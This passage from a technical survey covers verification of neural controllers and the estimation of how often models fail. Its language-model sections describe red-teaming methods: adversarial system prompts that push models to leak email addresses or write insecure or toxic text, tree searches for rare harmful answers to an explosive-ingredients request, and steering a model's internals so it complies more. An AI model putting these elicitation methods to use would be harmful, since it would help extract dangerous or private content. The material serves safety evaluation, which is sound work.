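In the example, with B running from −2 to 2 and ρ = 0.9, the "either" in the condition exempts the state 1.5. From any state in B with V below ρ, the next state is also in B and has a lower V, so the condition applies there too, and the one-step check covers all future time. The rate κ also limits how long settling takes. From just below 0.9, the distance drops below 0.1 within 21 steps.

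As in STL, "either ... or" becomes a maximum of margins and "both" becomes a minimum. α,β-CROWN then searches for a positive lower bound. Because there are only a few state variables, it splits the input box instead of the neurons, and it can bound tens of thousands of the smaller boxes at once.

At the target, both sides of the inequality are zero, so the margin has no positive lower bound there. In one of the tutorial's examples, the verifier therefore allows V to exceed the limit by up to 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, the proof shows that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero. For systems that evolve continuously, Li and colleagues instead leave out a small region around the target and prove that the system enters it and stays there.

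Some specifications require only that the system never leave a safe region. For these, engineers use a barrier function h, which is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. The verifier checks that h never falls faster than a fixed multiple of its own value. This limit shrinks to zero as the state approaches the edge, so h cannot become negative. This guarantee corresponds to an "always" in STL with no time limit.

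The systems are small. Li and colleagues use an oscillator with two state variables and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a system engineers usually describe with six. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use their own branch-and-bound method on six systems, including a similar quadrotor, a pendulum and a robot arm. Their method also bounds second and third derivatives, so it needs fewer boxes. The obstacle to larger systems is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. By comparison, one of the falsification competition's models, an F-16 fighter, has 16 continuous variables.

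Training can make the proof easier. A common approach is to add the counterexamples that the verifier finds to the training data. Because α,β-CROWN's bounds are differentiable, training can also raise the lower bound directly. For the quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that the tool verified a controller trained this way five times as fast as one trained on counterexamples.

### Where the system can be at a given time

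Reachability analysis computes the set of states a system can be in after a given time. If none of the sets up to some deadline contains an unsafe state, the system is safe until then. Most tools compute the set after one step, enclose it in a simple shape, and use that shape as the start of the next step. The shape can include states the system can't reach, and this excess can grow quickly, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose each step turns the state by 45° around the origin. An upright square of starting states becomes a tilted square, and the upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long as the original square's.

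DeepNNC, the tool presented in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023), treats the state at time t as a function of the starting state and finds that function's minimum and maximum with the saw-tooth search from DeepGO. It runs a separate search for each time, so no error carries over from earlier times.

The authors prove that the function is Lipschitz if the plant and the controller are. But the constant in their proof contains the factor

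e^(L · t)

where L limits how fast the plant's motion changes with its state. With L = 2 and t = 5 seconds, this factor is about 22,000, which would make the search hopeless. DeepNNC therefore estimates the constant from slopes, as DeepGO can, and can even use a separate estimate for each interval. Its soundness theorem, which promises a valid range at any moment of the search, holds only if these estimates are high enough.

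On six small benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues report that it was on average 768 times as fast as ReachNN\*. But one benchmark accounts for 95% of ReachNN\*'s total time, and on the other five DeepNNC was about 80 times as fast. ReachNN\* and the other tools compared compute enclosures with explicit error bounds, so part of their extra time may go to providing a stronger guarantee.

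DeepNNC computed tighter ranges than the other tools. Its ranges were 4% to 8% tighter than the best competitor's on two benchmarks and much tighter on two others. Zhang and colleagues also simulated each system from 1,000 starting states, and all the results fell inside the computed ranges. In their own figures, the ranges are 1.8 to 26 times as large as the area the simulated states covered, although they describe the ranges as slightly larger.

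The largest test used an aircraft with 12 state variables, six of which had initial values that varied between 0.9 and 1. Within two seconds, the aircraft's sideways position and several angles left the permitted range. A single simulated flight that leaves the range is enough to confirm the violation, regardless of the estimated constant.

*ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) computes the network's Lipschitz constant with a convex program before the search, so its enclosures are guaranteed to contain every reachable state. α,β-CROWN can also produce sound ranges, but the tutorial chains them step by step, so the wrapping effect returns.

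### From the simulator to the machine

All of these results concern a model of the plant. A crash in simulation is a reason to test the real car, but an inaccuracy in the simulator may have caused it. AlexNet missed a computer-generated car on one desert road, but it might respond differently to the real scene. Real vehicles combine several cameras, radars and laser scanners, which Dreossi and colleagues name as an obstacle to practical use. Simulation can also miss real failures, since no optimiser can find a failure in rain if the simulator has no rain.

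A counterexample found by one program may not hold even when another program re-runs it. ARCH-COMP's organisers re-run the submitted inputs. They rejected some violations of a fuel-control requirement, which allowed throttle angles only below 61.2°, because the results file had rounded the tool's angles from just under this limit to exactly 61.2°. They also rejected some violations found by FalCAuN, which checks formulas only at discrete moments, because the signal met the requirement between those moments.

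A proof can allow for a limited amount of error in the model. The verifier treats the difference between model and reality as an additional input w, a disturbance of limited size, and checks the inequality for every allowed w. Suppose the system above goes from x to x² + w. If w stays between −0.09 and 0.09, a state within 0.9 of zero stays within 0.9, since 0.9² + 0.09 = 0.9. With a disturbance of 0.1, the state can leave that range. Even under a smaller disturbance, the system may never settle exactly at zero, and the proof can only show that it stays nearby.

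Wei and colleagues let the limit on the disturbance depend on the state, which suits a robot arm whose friction and load vary. But their limit is an assumption, and they tested their controllers only in simulation. To apply such a proof to a real arm, an engineer would have to measure how far the arm's motion departs from the equations. Finitely many measurements give statistical evidence for the limit, so the guarantee for the physical arm is no stronger than that evidence. The controller in the proof also receives the exact state, whereas a real one receives sensor readings, whose errors also need a limit.

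## BEAVER: bounding how often a language model breaks a rule

An image classifier gives the same output every time it receives the same input, but a chatbot usually doesn't. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running the model draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hardly any token gets a probability of exactly zero, so almost any response can occur, including one that breaks the rule. A developer therefore learns very little from a proof that a bad response exists, and it is more useful to know how often bad responses occur.

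Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a tool that bounds this number for one model and one prompt. Write μ(s) for the probability of a response s, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The chance that the model obeys the rule is

P = the sum over all complete responses s of 1[s obeys the rule] · μ(s)

The generalisation error in the section on MLS² is a sum of the same kind, but its probabilities are unknown. Here a program can compute the probability of any response from the model's output, so it can bound the sum without sampling. It uses branch and bound on groups of responses that begin the same way.

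### The oracle, the token trie and the two bounds

The oracle is a program that checks whether a response obeys the rule. It can use a list of forbidden words or be another neural network. BEAVER uses only the oracle's verdicts, but the oracle must always give the same verdict on the same response.

The token trie is a tree of possible responses. Its root is the empty response, each branch adds one token, and each node stores the text so far and its probability. To expand a node, BEAVER runs the model once on the prompt followed by that text, which gives the probability of every possible next token. BEAVER then adds a new node for each token, including the one that marks the end of the response.

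The frontier is the set of leaves, the nodes where the tree currently stops. Some are complete responses that the oracle has already judged. The rest are unsettled. The bounds on P are then

lower bound = the total probability of the complete responses found to obey

upper bound = 1 − the total probability of the responses found to break the rule

The gap between them is the probability of everything unsettled.

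Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. The first has probability 0.7 and obeys the rule, the second has probability 0.2 and breaks it, and the search has not yet explored the third, which has probability 0.1. The lower bound is 0.7. If the third response obeys, P is 0.8, so that is the upper bound. A developer who requires the model to obey at least 90% of the time can stop the search here, because P cannot reach 0.9.

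Suresh and colleagues use this threshold of 0.9 throughout. They call a prompt risky if both bounds are below it, safe if both are above it, and open otherwise. The word "safe" is rather strong, since such a prompt may still produce a bad response almost one time in ten.

The search goes faster if the oracle can judge unfinished responses. In one of the paper's examples, a toy model answers a request to list files with shell commands, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. The first run of the model gives the deleting command a probability of 0.12 and the permission command 0.05. If the oracle waits for complete responses, the search stops after eight runs with a lower bound of 0.58 and an upper bound of 0.91, which leaves the prompt undecided. Nothing written after a forbidden command can undo the violation, so the oracle can reject both commands immediately.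 The upper bound then falls to 0.83, which is low enough to classify the prompt as risky, and the search needs three fewer runs.

This shortcut is sound only if a response that starts by breaking the rule still breaks it when complete. That is true by definition for some rules, but Suresh and colleagues assume it for the insecure-code rule in their experiments, which combines 26 text patterns with 38 syntax queries. If later code could cancel a match, the upper bound might be too low.

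Modern vocabularies contain around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER does not keep every branch. At each expansion it keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping when they cover 99% of the probability or when it has kept 500. It includes the dropped probability in the upper bound, as if every dropped response obeyed the rule, so pruning widens the gap between the bounds but leaves them valid. In the experiments, pruning accounted for about 0.02 of the gap on the two tasks with longer responses.

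### Why the most probable branch comes first

BEAVER always expands the most probable unsettled leaf. It stops when no unsettled leaf has a probability above a cut-off, ε, or when its budget runs out. (The paper calls ε the tolerance, but here it limits each leaf and not the gap. In the shell example ε was 0.08, and eight small leaves still added up to a gap of 0.33.)

No other order reaches the cut-off in fewer runs of the model than expanding the most probable leaf first. Any verifier that builds the tree from the root must expand every unfinished beginning whose probability exceeds ε, or it would leave an unsettled leaf above the cut-off. Because a continuation is never more probable than its beginning, taking the most probable leaf first expands only these beginnings before reaching the cut-off.

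The argument also limits the number of runs the search needs. The probabilities of all beginnings of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. With ε = 0.001 and responses of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 runs, however large the vocabulary.

A developer who only wants a verdict may be able to reach one faster than BEAVER does. Suppose a response starts with A, at probability 0.6, or with B, at 0.4. B is a complete bad response, while A opens a predictable sentence of 30 tokens. If the oracle judges only complete responses, expanding the root and then B lowers the upper bound to 0.6, below the threshold of 0.9, in two runs. BEAVER would first use about 30 runs on the sentence that starts with A. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns the cut-off and not the threshold.

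Suresh and colleagues tried two other orders for exploring the tree on two of their models. One picked leaves at random in proportion to their probability, and the other favoured parts of the tree where violations had already been found. Both used 1.3 to 2.4 times as many runs and changed the number of risky prompts by at most two. On the code task, though, they certified 6 to 19 more prompts as safe, because they also explored leaves below the cut-off.

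### Three tasks and five models

The November 2026 version of the paper tests five models with published weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks:

- Privacy: the prompt gives five people's email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, and asks for a sixth person's address. A response of up to 16 tokens breaks the rule if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses.
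- Insecure code: the model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before a line known to be insecure. A response of up to 32 tokens breaks the rule if a detector finds an insecure pattern.
- Toxicity: the model finishes a provocative sentence in up to 32 tokens. The response breaks the rule if Detoxify, a neural classifier, scores any beginning of it at 0.5 or more for toxicity.

Every request came with an adversarial system prompt, an instruction designed to push the model into breaking the rule. For each task, Suresh and colleagues drew 300 combinations of request and instruction. The cut-off was 0.01 for privacy, with at most 500 runs of the model per prompt, and 0.001 for the other two tasks, with at most 2,500 runs. The table lists how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky, certified as safe, and left open.

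| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |
| All five | 768 / 641 / 91 | 592 / 214 / 694 | 969 / 218 / 313 |

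A model's result on one task is a poor predictor of its result on another. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts on toxicity, but on code it is close to Gemma-3-12B. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, has the most risky prompts on code.

On the code task, BEAVER left 46% of the cases open. Safety is harder to certify than risk, because the search must find complete responses that obey the rule and together make up 90% of the probability, while bad responses with a little over 10% are enough to prove risk. A harmless answer can also have many phrasings, each too improbable to explore. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99, and 69 of the 77 newly settled ones were safe, but the average number of runs per prompt rose from about 220 to over 6,000.

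The bounds are often wide. On toxicity, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.22 to 0.39, depending on the model. Gemma-3-12B's average bounds of 0.03 and 0.32 are enough to show that it is far below the threshold, but they do not give a precise rate.

With 32 prompts running in parallel, each prompt took about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds on the privacy task. All 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor (two H100s for the largest model). On the toxicity task, the Detoxify classifier took 73% of the time. The theorem does not include this time because it counts only runs of the language model.

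### Where the advantage over sampling comes from

Suresh and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampler that also gives sound bounds. The sampler draws complete responses at random and checks each one with the oracle. If a response is new, the sampler adds its probability to the lower bound or subtracts it from the upper bound, depending on the result. A repeated response uses up budget without changing either bound.

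| Task | Risky prompts, BEAVER relative to the sampler | Runs of the model, sampler relative to BEAVER | Left open by BEAVER | Left open by the sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | about equal | 13 times | 91 | 96 |
| Insecure code | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 694 | 889 |
| Toxicity | 7.6 times | 4.4 times | 313 | 1,172 |

An email address is short, and a few addresses hold most of the probability, so the sampler soon finds them all and then keeps redrawing them. Toxic sentences vary much more, and when the sampler draws one, it can subtract only that sentence's tiny probability. BEAVER rejects a sentence as soon as its beginning is toxic and subtracts the probability of every possible continuation at once. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it certified 93 prompts as risky, while the sampler certified 4. On safe prompts, where early rejection does not help, the counts were closer, at 74 for BEAVER and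 64 for the sampler.

The experiment with other search orders supports this explanation. When BEAVER picked leaves at random but kept the tree and the early checks, it certified as many risky prompts on toxicity as it did with its usual order, but needed a little over twice as many runs. So most of the factor of 7.6 comes from checking beginnings and recording what has already been searched. A sampler that stopped at the first toxic beginning and subtracted its whole probability would presumably close much of the gap with BEAVER.

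This sampler is also a much weaker baseline than an ordinary statistical test, which counts repeats as evidence. A budget of 2,500 runs is enough to generate 78 responses of 32 tokens, and if most of those are toxic, a confidence interval puts the true rate above 10% with very high confidence. BEAVER's advantage on such a prompt is that an unlucky sample can't make its verdict wrong.

### From one prompt to a population of prompts

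A certificate for one prompt does not apply to a paraphrase of it, so BEAVER's developers combine their bounds with sampling. They define a population of prompts, draw 300 at random, and classify each one with BEAVER. Only the choice of prompts is random. From the number of risky prompts in the sample, they compute a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the population. They count open prompts as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is also a valid lower limit on the true share.

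On the privacy task, the lower ends of the five models' 95% intervals run from 42.6% to 48.2%. So for each model separately, we can be 95% confident that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts make it output an Enron address more than one time in ten. The 99% intervals are a better basis for a statement about all five models at once, because their chances of error add up to at most 5%. The smallest of their lower ends is 40.8%.

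On the other tasks, the lower limits differ more between models. For insecure code, they are about 27% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. For toxicity, they range from about 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

The upper end of each interval bounds only the share of prompts that BEAVER labels risky. For Qwen3-4B on code, BEAVER labelled 103 prompts in the sample risky and left 143 open, so the true share of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

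The population of prompts is also artificial. The 10,000 privacy prompts combine 50 requests with variations on a single adversarial persona, made by inserting extra instructions at random. The 42% describes only this collection, not prompts from ordinary users, and a different persona could give a very different figure.

If the set of inputs is small, a developer can check all of them instead of sampling, and the results then need no confidence level. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, study a small GPT-2 model that reads six features of a machine part and writes a sequence of manufacturing steps. Only 7,840 parts are possible. Their method also builds a tree of tokens, drops improbable branches and counts the dropped probability in the upper bound. They applied it to every part outside the training and validation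 data. When the model had trained on 30% of the parts, they could certify for 97.1% of the remaining 4,312 that the model puts the steps in a permitted order with a probability of at least 0.9. When it had trained on 50%, they could certify this for all 2,744 remaining parts.

The same researchers had earlier applied model checking to much larger language models, including Llama and Mistral. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) restricted generation to a few of the most probable tokens at each step, so their results apply only to that restricted process.

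### Rare harm: a bound from one side

BEAVER's cut-off of 0.001 makes it unsuitable for very rare events. If every bad response has a probability of one in a million, BEAVER may stop before it finds any. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but looks for harmful responses directly, and computes only a lower bound on the chance of harm.

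The method first runs the model on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. The difference between the model's average internal states in the two groups gives a direction associated with harm. The search then prioritises beginnings of responses that are probable and whose internal state points in that direction. Whenever the oracle flags a beginning as harmful, the program adds its probability to the total. If the direction is useless, the search finds fewer harmful beginnings, but the total still can't exceed the true chance of harm, because it includes only responses the model can produce, counted at their actual probabilities.

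In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed about 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response, which put the chance of one between 0 and 5.2% with 95% confidence. The search proved a lower bound on that chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The lower bound for Microsoft's Phi-4, given a similar request, was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Numbers this small are of little use, since nearly any text has some probability above zero, and they leave the true rate almost as uncertain as before. The responses are more useful. In the Phi-4 test, the search found harmful answers after an opening token so unlikely that sampling would almost never have reached them. A developer could use such a finding in further training.

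Suresh and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with two models, giving it the budget that BEAVER had used. On code, it certified 12 prompts as risky with one model and 13 with the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxicity, it certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. It could not certify any prompt as safe, because it has no upper bound on harm. The threshold favours BEAVER, because proving that bad responses make up 10% of the probability requires finding the common ones, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare ones.

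### Length, temperature and the oracle

The responses in BEAVER's experiments are at most a line or two long, and a response that reaches the length limit counts as complete. Longer responses soon become too improbable to explore. If the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.97 at every step, its most likely 300-token response has a probability of about 0.0001, a tenth of the cut-off. The search would then stop before completing any response of that length, and the lower bound would stay at zero. BEAVER could still prove that a prompt is risky if the violations come early.

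For models that reason before answering, Suresh and colleagues got around this by sampling the long chain of reasoning and applying BEAVER only to the short answer after it. For one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the insecure-code detector, and in 80 of these cases BEAVER certified the answer as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line, so the mismatch did not show that the model reasoned safely and then acted otherwise.

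The main results also assume sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many deployed systems use a lower temperature, which favours probable tokens, and exclude improbable ones. When the researchers verified Qwen3-4B on code at temperature 0.7 with at most 20 candidate tokens per step, the number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 189, the number of open ones fell from 144 to 9, and the number of risky ones hardly changed. The search also needed only about a quarter as many runs. BEAVER can therefore handle such settings well, but a certificate for one setting does not apply to another, so a developer should verify the setting that users will get.

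Two runs with identical settings on Qwen3-4B gave different results for 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts, because the software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities. BEAVER treats these probabilities as exact, much as other verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, so a prompt whose bound is very close to 0.9 may be labelled wrongly.

BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so an outsider who can only send prompts to a chatbot cannot use it. Its developers intend it for models with published weights and for companies that check their own models before release.

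Above all, the bounds concern the oracle's verdicts, which may differ from what the developer cares about. The privacy oracle flags any address on its list, but where a company forms addresses from employees' names, a model may get one right by following the pattern of the five examples, without having memorised anything. In one of the tests by Nazeri and colleagues, an answer about Wi-Fi hacking counts as harmful if it mentions Scapy, an ordinary Python package for handling network traffic, so even a refusal that named the package would count. The verdicts also depend on the chosen threshold. In an earlier experiment on 318 toxic prompts, raising the Detoxify threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Each count is sound for its own definition of toxicity, but a person would have to read the responses to judge which definition is closer to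 the intended one.

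## Sampling: what statistical tests of the same properties establish

BEAVER bounds the failure rate for one prompt without sampling, but its results for a population of prompts require sampling. A tester can test many of the properties in the earlier sections by sampling alone, without needing the weights, a Lipschitz constant or a description of the network's layers.

### 2,995 clean tests or 430 million grid points

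Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs, counting each input by how likely the tester is to draw it. One random test misses the failures with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure rate of p = 0.001, the probability that n independent random tests all pass drops below 5% at n = 2,995. If 2,995 tests find no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than 0.1% of inputs. The 95% describes the procedure, which would pass a model that fails on 0.1% or more of inputs at most one time in twenty. For small p, the required number of tests is close to 3/p, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4,740 tests for the 0.1% limit.

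The formula does not contain the number of dimensions, whereas the number of points needed for a proof by grid grows exponentially with it. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the margin is at least 0.1 at every grid point, and the margin has Lipschitz constant K = 2, with distance measured as the largest change to any single input. With one input, 12 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 lie 1/11 apart. Every input value is then within 1/22 of a grid point, so the margin is at least 0.1 − 2/22, or about 0.009, everywhere. With eight inputs, the same spacing takes 12⁸ points.

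| Inputs | Grid points for a proof | Clean tests for "less than 0.1% fail" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2,995 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 2,995 |
| 8 | about 430 million | 2,995 |

With up to three inputs, the proof takes fewer runs of the model than the test. (Moving the grid points to the centres of equal cells saves one point per dimension, but eight inputs still need 214 million.)

If 2 is a true upper bound on the slope, the grid rules out every failure in the box, whatever the distribution of inputs. A model that passes all 2,995 tests, however, can still fail in a region that covers a wide range of every input. With eight inputs, a cube that spans 40% of each one's range fills only 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, of the box, so a model that fails throughout that cube has a 14% chance of passing every test.

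The proof in turn depends on K. Without it, 430 million good results at grid points do not even bound the share of failures, because the points are not random and the model could fail almost everywhere between them. The proof also covers only inputs inside the box. Nobody can define a box that contains exactly the pictures a runway camera might take, but a tester can still sample from a year of landing photographs.

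### Estimating very small failure rates

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as a range where it takes too much computation. One alternative is multi-level splitting, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted to neural networks. It works through a series of events that are each fairly common:

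1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random and compute the margin of each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them becomes the current level.
3. Copy the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin above the level.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by one tenth. If 30% of the current inputs break the specification after six rounds, the estimate is 0.3 × 10⁻⁶.

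Webb and colleagues tried this on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already settled 500 of its properties, of which 328 hold and 172 can be violated. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property, while plain sampling took about 3 minutes.

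For those eight properties, plain sampling found no failures in ten billion draws, which puts the share of failures below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence. That bound may well be correct for all eight, but it would be a mistake to report that the properties hold.

Splitting also stops if its estimate falls below a preset limit, and the program then reports zero. This zero is in one respect weaker evidence than a run of plain tests that finds no violations, because it has no confidence level. The estimate is accurate only if the random moves have spread the copies well. The method also follows falling margins, so it may miss a narrow dip in an otherwise flat function, as may a search that estimates K from slopes.

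The method can still measure things that a verifier cannot. Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to be provably robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and measured its failure rates during training. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The verifier that came with the training method ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

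### Rare answers and rare prompts

A language model's failure can be rare because few prompts cause it or because a given prompt seldom does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the second kind of rarity with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled its tokens randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

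To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal state so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁵ under the original model and 10⁻² under the altered one would count as one thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They can still be too high or too low, whereas the true value lies between BEAVER's lower and upper bounds.

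To estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tried yet, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small test set. They measure the probability p of the unwanted behaviour for each prompt, then fit a straight line to the ten highest values, with the logarithm of the number of prompts on one axis and −ln(−ln p) on the other. On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of p by a constant. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

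The method was tested on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for these requests, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can compute in a single run. It therefore understates the chance of getting the same information in any wording. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test set.

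That assumption can greatly affect the estimate. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to prompts to estimate how often a response runs to at least 20,000 tokens. A random procedure selects the 40 tokens of each prompt using a second model's representation of its vocabulary. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they estimated a probability of about 0.03% from 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in that many runs. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the estimate was 55% with one version of the prompt distribution and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates that users would experience.

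### Randomised smoothing: a worst-case guarantee from samples

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every input in a region, if the developer is willing to change the model. Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give an image after random noise has altered every pixel. TSS, which GeoRobust's developers used for comparison, applies the same idea to rotation and scaling.

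Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far such a label extends. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the label A. If p is above one half, g gives the label A to every image closer than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. R is 0.64 when σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

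The proof considers the worst possible f. Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The share of copies labelled A falls fastest if f's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. Even then, f labels more than half of the copies A until the shift reaches R. The argument assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size.

Smoothing thus supplies the known Lipschitz constant that DeepGO and GeoRobust lack for large networks. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. This function is positive where A has more than half of the probability, so it can serve as a margin. The certificate is then a saw-tooth with a single tooth, and only the tooth's height comes from sampling.

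To estimate that height, they ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, with the best noise level for each distance.

| Distance R | Correct and certified to this distance | Correct on the unaltered image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
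| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3% each. Certifying an image took 110 seconds.

Under the basic bound, the certified distance grows slowly with the number of samples. If all n copies get the label A, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). The certified distance is then at most 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and only about 4.3σ for a million. Using more noise certifies larger distances but makes the classifier less accurate.

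The guarantee also applies to g, not f. A product that relies on it has to run g, which means sampling again for every prediction. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the program returned no answer for 12% of the images because no label was far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies, it returned no answer for 1%.

### Counting the failing inputs

Quantitative verification estimates how many inputs in a set break the specification. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) do this for binarised networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*. Their tool, NPAQ, translates the network and the specification into a logical formula whose solutions are the inputs to be counted. A random hash function divides the solutions into groups of roughly equal size, and a solver lists the solutions in one group. If there are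 1,024 groups and the solver finds 30 solutions in one, the estimate is 1,024 × 30, or about 30,700.

By default, NPAQ's estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80% confidence, and the user can choose a smaller factor or a higher confidence. Because the error bound is relative, it also applies to tiny counts. If only five of 2⁹⁶ inputs failed, plain sampling would almost certainly miss them, but an NPAQ estimate of zero would fall outside the error bound.

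Baluta and colleagues tested digit classifiers on images of 10 × 10 black or white pixels. Flipping at most two pixels gives 5,051 images. Their least accurate network, which classified 76% of ordinary test images correctly, gave a different label to an average of 561 of these, or 11%. Their most accurate network, which classified 88% correctly, gave a different label to 13%. In 11 of 16 comparisons, the network trained without adversarial training had fewer failing inputs than the one trained with it. Their tool, NPAQ, solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, but the networks had at most about 51,000 parameters.

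For larger networks, three of the same researchers turned to sampling. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the share of failing inputs is below a threshold. They call it sound, although its answer may be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses. The simplest approach is to estimate the share precisely and compare it with the threshold. Under a standard formula, distinguishing a share of 10% from one of 10.1% with 99% confidence requires 55 million samples, which would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor for a large image classifier. But in most cases the share is not so close to the threshold. For example, 44 tests without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that the share is below 10%. PROVERO reduces the number of samples by trying easier comparisons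 of this kind.

Counting failures can rank two models differently from a worst-case search. Suppose one classifier has no failures within a distance of 0.3 of an image but fails on most inputs just beyond, and a second has a few isolated failures at a distance of 0.1. A worst-case search ranks the first higher because its nearest failure is further away. Baluta and colleagues point out that the second is the better starting point for randomised smoothing, where only the share of failures matters.

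### Weighting failures by expected use

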